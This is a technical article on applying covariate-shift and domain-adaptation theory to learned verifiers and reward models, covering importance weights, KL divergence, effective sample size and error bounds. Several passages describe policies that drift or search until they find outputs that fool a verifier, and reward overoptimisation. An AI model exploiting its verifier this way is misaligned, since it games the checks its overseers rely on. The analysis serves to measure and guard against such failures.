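# Covariate Shift and Domain Adaptation Theory Applied to Learned Verifiers

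## Verifiers, drifting policies and covariate shift

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether another model's output is correct. It takes a problem and a candidate output, such as a maths question with a worked solution or a bug report with a proposed code change, and returns a verdict or a score. It is trained on examples that people or automatic checks have already marked right or wrong. The model whose outputs it judges is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Developers keep changing the policy, but the verifier has been trained only on outputs from an older version. Statisticians studied this kind of mismatch well before large language models existed. They call the simplest case covariate shift, and domain adaptation is the wider study of how a model trained on one source of data performs on another. For verifiers, the theory partly answers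 the question of whether one that was accurate on last month's policy is still accurate on today's.

### What a learned verifier does

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as symbolic verifiers. It distinguishes them from learned verifiers and from hybrids that run tests and then use a learned judge to assess style or safety. A symbolic verifier involves no learning and applies a fixed rule to every input. A learned verifier can assess work for which nobody has written a rule, such as proofs in ordinary English, but the evidence for its accuracy comes from particular examples.

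Many authors write "reward model" instead of "verifier". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as near synonyms and defines a reward model as a function from a problem and a line of reasoning to a number. The survey distinguishes models that output only a score from generative models that write a critique first. It also distinguishes models that grade a whole solution from "process" models that grade each step. These distinctions matter little for the theory, because all of these models ultimately map an input to a score, which a threshold turns into acceptance or rejection.

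In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early recipe for training a verifier, using GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They trained a generator for two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained the verifier on these labeled solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct. All the verifier's training examples therefore came from one generator at one point in that generator's training. The researchers stopped at two passes because the variety of the generated solutions began to collapse with more training, so a later version of the generator would have given the verifier a narrower set of examples.

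Verifiers have two main uses. One is to choose among sampled outputs. The policy answers the same problem many times, and the system returns the answer the verifier scores highest. With the 4-billion-parameter verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026), accuracy on the competition problems of MATH500 rose from 73.8% when it chose among 32 solutions to 79.0% when it chose among 128. Choosing can only help if at least one candidate is correct. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure separately how often a coding agent produces a correct patch and how often its verifier, a test the agent writes for its own patch, leads to a correct one being selected. After training, eight attempts contained at least one correct repair for 60.7% of 270 held-out issues, but the selected patch was correct for only 50.5%, a gap of ten points due to the verifier's selection errors.

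The other use of a verifier is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make highly scored outputs more likely. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to predict those scores. They then trained a proof generator with the verifier's score as its reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method for making chatbots agreeable, works the same way, except that the scoring model is trained on human preferences between two replies instead of marks for correctness.

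### Why the policy changes

Further training is the most obvious cause of drift in a policy's outputs, and when the verifier supplies the reward, that drift is intended. Training changes the kinds of mistake a policy makes as well as their number. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) reports an example on GSM8K, where an output counted as a success only if the answer was right and inside a prescribed box. Preference training raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, and the share of failures that had the box rose from 16% to 96%. A verifier trained on the earlier failures would have learned mostly from badly formatted answers, but would now have to judge correctly formatted ones with wrong numbers.

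Developers can retrain the verifier as the policy changes. Shao and colleagues did so because their improving generator kept producing proofs with flaws the current verifier could miss. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which updates the reward model on the policy's own outputs, and RL Tango, which trains the generator and verifier together. Retraining narrows the gap between the two models but doesn't remove it, because the policy changes again after each update. Without retraining, a verifier can quickly become less reliable. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a frozen judge of generated images agreed less and less with an outside panel as the policy changed.

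Replacing the policy causes a more abrupt shift. A team switches to a stronger model but keeps the old verifier, because labels are expensive and the verifier seemed to work. The new model may lay out its solutions differently, or attempt problems that the old one always failed.

Selection is easier to overlook because it changes which outputs are used without changing the policy's weights. If a system samples many solutions and returns the one with the top score, the solutions users see are skewed towards those the verifier overrates. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved as they raised the number of candidates per problem to 400, then got worse. They suspected that a wide enough search turns up solutions that fool the verifier. Retrying has a similar effect. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe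 a model that is told its third step is wrong, replaces that step and tries again until something passes. The reasoning that passes may be very different from the reasoning on which the verifier's error rate was established.

### Notation and the two kinds of error

Let x stand for one input to the verifier, meaning a problem together with a candidate output. Let y be its correctness label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and let h(x) be the verifier's verdict. The training distribution P describes the inputs on which the verifier learned, and the current distribution Q describes the inputs it meets now. Each arises in two steps, a draw of a problem and then a draw of an output from the policy:

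P(x) = (old probability of the problem) × (probability that the old policy gives this output to it)

Q(x) = (current probability of the problem) × (probability that the current policy gives this output to it)

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) factor the two distributions this way. The factorisation separates a change in the problems from a change in the policy. If the training data came from several old policies, the old policy in the first line is their weighted mixture. Drift means the movement of Q away from P, whatever its cause.

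The same notation covers selection, with Q describing either everything the policy samples or only the outputs that are selected and reach a user. A verifier can have a low error rate on the first distribution and a high one on the second, so anyone who quotes its error rate should say which distribution it refers to.

Error is the probability of a wrong verdict:

err_P(h) = probability that h(x) ≠ y, when x comes from P

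err_Q(h) = probability that h(x) ≠ y, when x comes from Q

The definition allows labels to be partly random. If a sum has one right answer, x determines y, but if competent graders disagree about a proof, x determines only the probability that y is 1. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues for allowing this randomness, on the grounds that noisy labels and hidden influences are common in practice.

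A wrong verdict can be a false acceptance, where the verifier passes an incorrect output, or a false rejection, where it rejects a correct one. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, call these soundness errors and completeness errors. They explain that the two differ in severity because after a false acceptance the system may build further steps on the mistake, while after a false rejection it can often just run the policy again. Mohsin and colleagues weight the two errors differently in their training reward, deducting 0.5 for a false acceptance and 0.25 for a false rejection.

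A single error rate doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Suppose a verifier misjudges ten of 1,000 solutions, an error rate of 1%, and 600 of the solutions are correct. If all ten errors are false acceptances, the verifier accepts 2.5% of the incorrect solutions (10 of 400), and about 1.6% of the solutions it accepts are incorrect (10 of 610). If all ten are false rejections, it accepts no incorrect solutions and loses only ten of the 600 correct ones. This difference matters a great deal for selection, and even more for reinforcement learning.

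### Covariate shift

"Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, who had sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, where the inputs that a researcher observes follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. A telephone survey may reach too many retired people, for example, even though a retired person who answers is typical of retired people. Shimodaira's remedy was to multiply each observation by a weight, the ratio of the two densities at that input. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the definition that machine learning took from this work. In the present notation it has two conditions:

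P(x) ≠ Q(x)

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For a verifier, the second condition means that a solution's correctness depends only on the problem and the solution's text. If the old and current policies write identical solutions to the same problem, those solutions are either both right or both wrong.

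Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this reading to reward models. Annotators compare replies from the starting policy, the reward model learns from those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from where it started. The result can be overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people find the replies no better or even worse. The paper treats this as a case of covariate shift, on the assumption that an annotator's preference between two given replies does not depend on which version of the policy wrote them.

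The definition has a consequence that is easy to miss. Let e(x) be the probability that the verifier is wrong on input x. As long as nobody retrains the verifier and the second condition holds, e(x) is the same function before and after the drift. The two error rates are just two averages of it:

err_P(h) = average of e(x) over P

err_Q(h) = average of e(x) over Q

A verifier's error can therefore change a great deal even when its behaviour on every input stays the same. Suppose a verifier accepts every solution that divides both sides of an equation by something that might be zero, that all of these solutions are incorrect, and that the verifier makes no other mistakes. If 1% of the old policy's solutions contain such a division, the verifier's error on P is 1%. If training has made these divisions more common, so that 30% of current solutions contain one, the error on Q is 30%. If training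 has eliminated them, the error on Q is zero. Drift can lower the error as well as raise it, and err_P alone is not enough to determine which has happened.

The next question is what a low error under P implies about the error under Q. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* poses the problem in its usual form, which is to bound the error under Q by the error under P plus some measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Ordinary learning theory does not give such a bound. Its typical guarantee, which Balcan and colleagues worked out for verifiers in their 2025 paper, is that a verifier learned from enough labelled examples from a fixed distribution will very probably have a low error on new examples from that same distribution.

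### A running example

The numbers below describe one imaginary verifier. Its developers trained it on 10,000 labelled solutions to maths problems, all from the same old policy and each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Its error on fresh solutions from that policy is 1%. The developers have since trained the policy further and want the verifier to judge three later checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) on the same problems. The checkpoints are at KL divergences of 1, 3 and 10 nats from the old policy.

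KL divergence, written KL(Q||P), is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over inputs from Q, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If Q is one of the new checkpoints and P is the old policy, the checkpoint's outputs are on average (as a geometric mean) about 2.7 times as probable under the checkpoint as under the old policy at 1 nat, 20 times at 3 nats and 22,000 times at 10 nats. Over 500 tokens, 10 nats comes to 0.02 nats per token, or a factor of 1.02 for each token, so someone who read a few solutions from the 10-nat checkpoint might well notice nothing unusual.

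The developers now have several decisions to make, roughly in this order. They must determine whether the change is covariate shift, measure how far each checkpoint has moved, and check whether it produces kinds of output that the 10,000 solutions didn't cover. If the coverage is good enough, they can consider reweighting the old data and retraining. They must also judge whether a theoretical bound is useful without new labels, and whether its predictions match what happened to other verifiers on new generators. If the policy was trained against this same verifier, they must account for that too. Then they choose how many new labels to buy for an audit, and whether to keep, retrain or retire the verifier.

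## Deciding whether the change is covariate shift

The developers of the imaginary verifier can decide whether the change is covariate shift before they measure anything. Covariate shift requires P(y | x) = Q(y | x), which for a verifier means that the same text, on the same problem, would receive the same label whichever policy wrote it. If this condition holds, the theory of covariate shift applies. Otherwise, some of the old labels are wrong for the new policy, and reweighting the old data won't correct them.

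The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label. Correctness labels fit this rule because the text determines them. If the distribution of labels given the input differs between training and test, however, the assumption is wrong, and *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) proves that any sufficiently flexible model fitted to the training data by maximum likelihood must then have some error on the test data. More training data can't remove this error, because it only fits the model more closely to the old labels.

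Developers can also run the test by taking 200 old solutions, removing anything that identifies the policy, and having them relabelled by the procedure used for the current policy's outputs. Graders are not perfectly consistent, so a few labels will change even under the old procedure. If repeating the old procedure changes four labels and using the current one changes thirty, the labelling has changed.

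This check can't cover texts the old policy never wrote. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* includes a proof that the training distribution does not determine P(y | x) where it assigns no probability. For mathematics, the definition of covariate shift still applies, because the subject's rules determine a solution's label even if nobody has written it yet. The paper's remedy is to pair each new input with nearby old ones and compare their labels. That seems risky for verifiers, since two solutions that differ by one minus sign are close but can have opposite labels.

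### Labels for answers and labels for steps

A label made by comparing the final answer with a stored one passes the test. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets a 1 whichever policy wrote it. If the developers switched to a stricter answer checker, the labeling rule would change, so they should keep one checker or relabel everything with the new one.

Labels for the validity of a single reasoning step also satisfy the covariate shift assumption if someone judges the step itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes step correctness as an intrinsic property of the reasoning, which should not vary with the policy. But human step labels are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. They have a policy complete the solution from a given step several times and check whether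 each attempt reaches the right answer. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds.

These labels fail the test because a verifier trained on them estimates the finishing model's potential to reach the answer, as *SCAN* (2025) explains, rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a good label if the finishing model is capable enough to notice and repair it, and a correct step can get a bad label if the model is weak and makes a mistake afterward.

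Xie and colleagues compared such hard labels from seven Qwen models with human labels for the same steps. Agreement ranged from 61% to 66.5%, and larger models did no better. On F1 (which combines precision and recall), a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.698 and a general model with 32 billion scored 0.549. The researchers then used another language model to find successful attempts in which a later step explicitly corrected the step being tested, and counted those attempts as failures. This raised F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 for the general 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that repaired mistakes account for much of the noise.

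### Splitting the error of a success-rate verifier

Call a policy's probability of finishing correctly from a given step its value at that step. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the verifier's error at a step as follows:

score − current value = (score − old value) + (old value − current value)

The difference between the score and the old value is the verifier's error, due to limited data or imperfect training. The difference between the old value and the current value arises only because the policy changed, and it would remain even if the verifier had learned its training labels perfectly.

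Take a step from which the old policy succeeds 20% of the time and the new one 80%. A verifier that has learned the old value exactly gives the step 0.20, and its error is

0.20 − 0.80 = (0.20 − 0.20) + (0.20 − 0.80) = 0 − 0.60

If the system drops every step that scores below 0.5, it will drop this one, even though the current policy usually succeeds from it. The text of the step hasn't changed, and an importance weight depends only on how often that text occurs, so weighting can't correct the score.

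Hard labels can hide such a change. With eight attempts, this step has an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of getting a hard label of 1 under the old policy and a more than 99.9% chance under the new one. But for a harder step, whose success rate rises from 2% to 20%, the chance rises from 15% to 83%.

Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts of the error in a verifier for problems that combine text and images. To estimate the verifier's own error, they compared its scores with success rates obtained in the same way as the training labels. The errors centred on zero for held-out problems from a dataset used in training, and were substantially larger on Geometry3K, which was not used in training. To estimate the effect of the policy, they had a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finish each partial solution 16 times, and subtracted its success rate from the verifier's score. The scores were too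 high on average for problems from a dataset used in training, and more so for problems from one that was not.

That subtraction gives the total error, so it doesn't isolate the part due to the policy. On the familiar dataset, the verifier's own error was probably small on average, and most of the bias plausibly comes from the weaker policy. On the unfamiliar dataset, the two causes are mixed. To measure the policy's part alone, developers can leave the verifier out, have both policies finish the same steps, and subtract one success rate from the other. They need many steps, because 16 attempts at a step with a 50% success rate give a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

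The direction of the bias also matters. Qiao and colleagues considered a policy weaker than the one the labels came from, so their method lowers scores. If the policy has instead improved from 20% to 80%, lowering its scores would make them less accurate.

Differences of this size occur in practice. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models with one step verifier on the 500 problems of MATH500. A single attempt succeeded 23% of the time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 80% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. The verifier's calibration error, the average gap between its scores and the observed success rates, was 0.279 for the Llama model and 0.098 for the Qwen model. The two calibration errors don't isolate the policy effect, because each model wrote its own steps and the verifier's training labels didn't come from Monte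 Carlo estimation alone.

Park and colleagues also ran a second, cleaner experiment. They used the verifier's score on the bare question, before any model had written a step, to decide how many solutions to sample, up to 64. Each question got the same score whichever model would answer it, and all six models got a budget of about one solution per question. With that budget, the Llama model reached 23% accuracy, compared with 48% with all 64 solutions. After the researchers adjusted the verifier using success rates measured on 500 training questions, the Llama model got 64% of the full budget and reached 46% accuracy.

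This adjustment requires only problems with known answers and enough computing time for the current policy to finish partial solutions, not human graders. Adding the policy's identity to the verifier's input would also make the label depend only on the input again, but the training data would then contain no examples for the new policy.

### When the verifier uses only part of the text

Even when correctness labels pass the test, the same score can indicate a different probability of correctness if the verifier uses less of the text than the label depends on. The verifier might receive only the final answer or a truncated solution, or it might receive the full text but rely on surface features. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores of leading reward models, while altering numbers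 in the solution or disrupting its reasoning changed them a great deal. Such a model may score a fluent solution to the wrong problem as highly as a fluent solution to the right one.

Suppose graders mark the whole derivation, but the verifier receives only the problem and the final answer. The made-up counts below cover 100 solutions from each policy, all ending in the expected answer. Assume both policies reach that answer equally often.

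| Solutions ending in the expected answer | Old policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation (correct) | 90 | 60 |
| Flawed derivation (incorrect) | 10 | 40 |

The probability that a solution is correct given its whole text is the same under both policies, since a sound derivation is correct and a flawed one incorrect whichever policy wrote it. But the probability given only the final answer has fallen from 90% to 60%. If a verifier learned to give this answer a score of 0.9, that score was well calibrated on the old policy and is now far too high. Training that rewards a policy only for its final answers could easily produce such a change.

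Importance weights computed from the final answer would not correct for the change, because both policies give that answer equally often, so the weight is 1. Weights computed from the whole text do work. Sound derivations are now 0.67 times as common as before and flawed ones four times as common, and applying those weights to the old counts gives 60 sound derivations and 40 flawed ones. The developers can therefore reweight correctly even for a verifier that reads only the last line, as long as they have kept the full texts.

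Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows when a reduced input is safe. If Q puts no probability where P puts none, covariate shift in the full input is guaranteed to carry over to the reduced input only when the reduced input is statistically sufficient. This means that, under P, the discarded part adds no information about the label beyond what the retained part gives. In the table, the derivation adds a great deal of information. The same loss can occur when developers train a network to represent both policies' outputs alike, since matching representations need not have matching labels (*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, 2019).

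An accept-or-reject verdict keeps very little of the information in the text. Tasche gives an example in which the input is a single number that follows a bell curve within each class, and the target inputs are generally larger than the source inputs. Covariate shift holds for the number but fails once any threshold turns it into a yes or no. The share of a verifier's accepted solutions that are correct can therefore change even when covariate shift holds perfectly for the text. If 98% of accepted solutions were correct last month, developers can't assume that the same share is correct today.

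### Human preferences

A reward model trained on preferences usually doesn't receive the annotators' instructions or a record of who they were. Ackermann and colleagues assume that neither matters to the shift, and they use this assumption to derive the weight for a labelled comparison. The weight is the probability of the prompt, the two replies and the annotator's choice under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old one. The probability of the choice is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving only the ratios for the two replies. The cancellation is valid only if preferences pass the same-text test.

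The cancellation fails if the annotators or their instructions change. Suppose 70% of the old annotators preferred the longer of two replies, but only 40% do under new instructions that favour brevity. Old comparisons in which annotators preferred the longer reply should now count 0.57 times as much (0.4/0.7), and those in which they preferred the shorter reply should count twice as much (0.6/0.3). The two policies' probabilities contain no information about these factors, so the developers would have to estimate them by giving old pairs of replies to the new annotators. Telling annotators which model wrote a reply can cause the same problem, even if the instructions stay the same.

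### Label shift

A different simple model starts from the labels. In label shift, which Kimura and Hino call target shift, the share of correct outputs changes while the outputs within each class keep their distribution:

P(y) ≠ Q(y)

P(x | y) = Q(x | y)

For a verifier, label shift would mean that the new policy is right more often, but its correct solutions are like the old correct ones and its mistakes are like the old mistakes. The false acceptance and false rejection rates would then stay the same. As Tasche notes, label shift also still holds after any reduction of the input, so developers could work from the verdicts alone.

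Suppose that 60% of the old policy's solutions are correct and that the verifier accepts 2% of the incorrect ones and rejects 0.33% of the correct ones, for a total error of 1%. The verifier now accepts 89.9% of the new policy's solutions. Let q be the share that are correct. Under label shift,

0.899 = q × 0.9967 + (1 − q) × 0.02

which gives q = 90% and a total error of 0.5%. Kimura and Hino describe a general version of this calculation, which uses the table of a classifier's right and wrong verdicts for each class. But suppose the new policy's mistakes are subtler and the verifier accepts 20% of them. The same acceptance rate then means that about 88% of solutions are correct and that the error is 2.7%, more than five times the estimate. The acceptance rate alone doesn't reveal which case holds.

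Improving a policy usually breaks the label shift assumption, because training removes some kinds of mistake faster than others. Mistakes that are easy to catch often go first, which may be one reason verifiers reject a smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger generators. Neither covariate shift nor label shift held in the GSM8K experiment by Cieślak and Łubiński, where a success needed both the right answer and a prescribed box. The presence of the box can be treated as a crude verifier. Before training, 30% of outputs were successes. All of these had the box, as did 16% of the failures, so 73% of boxed outputs were successes. After training, almost 99% of outputs had the box. Assuming covariate shift gives a success rate of about 72% after training, and assuming label shift gives 98%, but the true rate was 65%.

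The covariate shift assumption failed there only because the box is a small part of the text. If the input had been the whole output, the same outputs would have received the same labels before and after training. The developers in the running example can treat the change as covariate shift, provided that their labels record the correctness of whole solutions and that they keep the full texts. They should compute any weights from the complete solutions and check that the verifier doesn't cut off the longer ones.

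## Measuring how far the policy has moved

If the change is covariate shift, the developers can compare the two policies without new labels. They use the importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of how often the current policy produces input x to how often the old policy did.

### The weighting identity

Write E_P[f] and E_Q[f] for the averages of a function f over inputs from P and from Q. Then

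E_Q[f] = Σ Q(x) f(x) = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · f(x) = E_P[w f]

The middle step multiplies and divides by P(x), so it fails if Q produces inputs that P never does. If f(x) is e(x), the probability that the verifier is wrong on x, the identity becomes

err_Q(h) = E_P[w e]

Developers can therefore estimate the verifier's error on the new policy from old labels by multiplying each old mistake by its weight and averaging over all the old solutions. They should use labelled solutions on which the verifier didn't train, because it will have fitted the labels of the others. The same weights can also be used in the training loss. If f is 1 everywhere, the identity gives E_P[w] = 1, so weights with an average far from 1 are either miscalculated or come from too small a sample.

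In the earlier example, the verifier misses possible divisions by zero, and the share of solutions containing one rose from 1% to 30%. If nothing else changed, each of these solutions has a weight of 30, and every other solution has a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The average of w e over the old solutions is 0.01 × 30 = 30%, which matches the verifier's error on the new policy's solutions, and the calculation needed no labels from the new policy.

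### Computing the weight

In most applications of covariate shift, nobody knows P or Q. A survey researcher can't look up the probability that a particular person answers the phone. Language models are unusual because they assign a probability to every token, given the text before it, and the probability of a whole solution is the product of these. If the problems haven't changed, then

w(x) = (q₁/p₁) × (q₂/p₂) × … × (q₅₀₀/p₅₀₀)

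where q and p are the probabilities that the current and old policies give to each token of a 500-token solution. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compute weights for whole chat responses this way. They feed the stored text to both models, add up each model's log-probabilities and subtract one total from the other. The weight needs no estimation.

However, the product is very sensitive to small changes in the policy. If the current policy makes each token in a 500-token solution 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the usual response in reinforcement learning, which is to weight each token by its own ratio instead of forming the product. This makes training more stable, but it is an approximation, because weighting a verdict on a whole solution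 correctly requires the full product.

The probabilities must also be those each policy actually sampled with, under its own temperature and system prompt. They can also vary with the software. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds that the programs that generate text and the programs that train on it give different token probabilities for the same model weights. The average difference was small, but for the worst tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, enough for one token to change w by a factor of about 2.7. Summary measures can miss the problem. In one run, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 training steps, while estimates of KL divergence stayed close to those of a run without mismatch. Developers can test their software by computing w for the old policy against itself, which should give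 1 every time.

Sometimes the probabilities aren't available. A commercial service may withhold them, the team may have deleted the old checkpoint, or the system may show users only the best of several samples. The developers then have to estimate w from unlabelled old and current outputs. A common method is to train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an output a probability c of being current, that output's estimated weight is c/(1 − c). A probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9, and 0.99 gives 99, so small errors in c near 1 cause large errors in the weight.

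Most earlier theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that the ratio was bounded or known exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They first estimate the ratio of Q to a mixture of P and Q, which for an equal mixture is 2w/(w + 1) and can't exceed 2. They then cap this estimate and convert it into an estimate of w. They prove that the final estimate converges to the true ratio as the number of unlabelled samples grows, provided that the mixture ratio is smooth enough and that w has a finite moment of some order above two under P.

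That is progress, but it probably helps less with long texts than with ordinary numerical data. A weight of 30 corresponds to a mixture ratio of 1.94 and a weight of 1,000 to 1.998, so telling large weights apart still requires very precise estimates of the ratio. The moments of a 500-token product may be finite but still enormous. The method also takes numerical inputs, so the developers would have to convert each solution into a vector. If the conversion loses a minus sign, the weight won't reflect it.

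### KL divergence and the length of the output

In terms of the weight, the KL divergence of a checkpoint is

KL(Q||P) = E_Q[log w]

Developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling solutions from the current policy and averaging log w. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative although the true value never is. They reduce the noise by replacing the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. The variance of the new estimate is never higher, and the method adds no computation.

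This works because KL divergence adds up over tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) includes a proof that the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, where the preceding text comes from the first distribution, here Q. The reason is simply that log w is a sum over tokens, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For the last of the three checkpoints,

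0.02 nats per token × 500 tokens = 10 nats

The same drift per token gives 1 nat over 50 tokens and 100 nats over 5,000. The total doesn't show where the drift is, since an average of 10 nats across problems could come from 100 nats on one problem in ten and no change on the rest.

### Effective sample size and a bound on the error

Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of w, a few huge weights have little effect on it. They have a much larger effect on the second moment, E_P[w²], which largely determines how precise a weighted estimate is. The second moment is 1 if the policies are identical and larger otherwise. Effective sample size (ESS) converts it into a number of labels:

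ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ n / E_P[w²]

As *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains, the variance of a weighted average shrinks in proportion to 1/ESS rather than 1/n, where n is the number of samples. ESS is n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if a single sample has nearly all the weight. In the division example, E_P[w²] is 0.01 × 30² + 0.99 × 0.71², or about 9.5, so 10,000 old solutions would be worth about as much as 1,050 from the current policy. This is a rule of thumb, since the true variance also depends on whether the verifier's mistakes have high weights.

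The second moment also limits the verifier's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Applied to the weighting identity, this gives

err_Q(h) = E_P[w e] ≤ √(E_P[w²] · E_P[e²]) ≤ √(E_P[w²] · err_P(h))

The last step holds because e lies between 0 and 1, so e² is never larger than e. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves a more general inequality that includes this one, and shows that it is nearly the best possible from the second moment alone. The paper's worst case is a shift that makes every input the model gets wrong more common by the same factor. The division example has this form, and the bound there is √(9.5 × 0.01) = 31%, just above the true error of 30%.

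For small drifts the bound is poor. With no drift at all, it gives √0.01 = 10% for a verifier whose error is 1%. Subtracting their averages from w and e before applying the same inequality solves this problem:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + √((E_P[w²] − 1) · err_P(h) · (1 − err_P(h)))

With no drift, this version gives 1%, and in the division example it gives exactly 30%.

### The three checkpoints

The developers have each checkpoint's KL divergence but need the second moment of the weights w. They can calculate it from the KL divergence if they assume that log w is normally distributed. This is a reasonable first guess because log w is a sum of hundreds of terms, but tokens aren't independent, and real weights can have more extreme values than the assumption implies.

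Let s² be the variance of log w under P. Because E_P[w] = 1, the mean of log w under P must be −s²/2. Under Q, the variance is the same and the mean is +s²/2. The KL divergence is therefore s²/2, and

E_P[w²] = exp(s²) = exp(2 KL)

so the effective fraction of the old sample is exp(−2 KL). With an error of 1% on the old policy, the simple form of the bound is 0.1 × exp(KL).

| KL divergence | Effective fraction | Value of 10,000 old labels | Bound on error |
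|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 13.5% | about 1,350 | 27% |
| 3 nats | 0.25% | about 25 | vacuous (over 200%) |
| 10 nats | 0.0000002% | none | vacuous |

At 1 nat, the old labels are still useful. They are equivalent to 1,350 labels, enough to estimate a 1% error rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. At 3 nats they are equivalent to only 25 labels, and with a 1% error rate, a sample of 25 would contain no mistakes more than three-quarters of the time.

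The bound is much less useful than the reweighted labels. It reaches 100% at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, and a verifier ten times as accurate would raise that only to about 3.5 nats. Even the better version of the bound guarantees an error below 5% only when the KL divergence is under about 0.075 nats, or 0.00015 nats per token, and few useful training runs would change a policy so little.

### How many samples importance sampling needs

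Importance sampling estimates an average over Q from weighted samples of P. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about exp(KL(Q||P)) samples are necessary and sufficient. Roughly speaking, a typical output of Q is exp(KL) times less probable under P, so a smaller sample from P is unlikely to contain enough of them. For the 10-nat checkpoint, that means about 22,000 samples.

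The theorem is useful only if log w stays close to its mean when the outputs come from Q. If log w typically differs from its mean by s, the sufficient number of samples is exp(KL) multiplied by exp of a few s, and the necessary number is exp(KL) divided by a similar factor. At 10 nats, exp(KL) is about 22,000 samples. Under the normal assumption, s is then about 4.5, so going one s either way gives a range from 250 to 1.9 million.

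"Necessary" here means only that, with too few samples, importance sampling fails for some function f. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this for the constant function 1, whose estimate comes out too low. A particular verifier's error might take fewer samples to estimate.

At 3 nats, exp(KL) is about 20, which is roughly the number of old samples at which the weighted average starts to be near the right value. The developers have 10,000 old labels, 500 times that threshold, but their ESS is only 25. Their estimate is therefore only as precise as one from 25 fresh labels from Q, which is too few to measure a 1% error.

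*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that exp(KL) is never larger than the second moment, E_P[w²]. Under the normal assumption, the second moment is the square of exp(KL). The paper also proposes an effective sample size based on KL divergence, for cases where the second moment is infinite. Under the normal assumption, this formula gives effective sample sizes of about 3,700, 500 and 0.5 for the 10,000 labels at the three checkpoints. Reports of effective sample size should state which formula was used, since different formulas can give different results.

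In practice, the old sample can make the weights look better than they are. Chatterjee and Diaconis used samples of 100 fair coin tosses to stand in for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give a required sample size of about 3,700 based on exp(KL) and 2.8 million based on the variance. The standard deviation they estimated from the samples stayed fairly small throughout, falsely suggesting that the estimate had converged. A sample that misses the high-weight outputs contains only small weights, so you can't tell from it what is missing.

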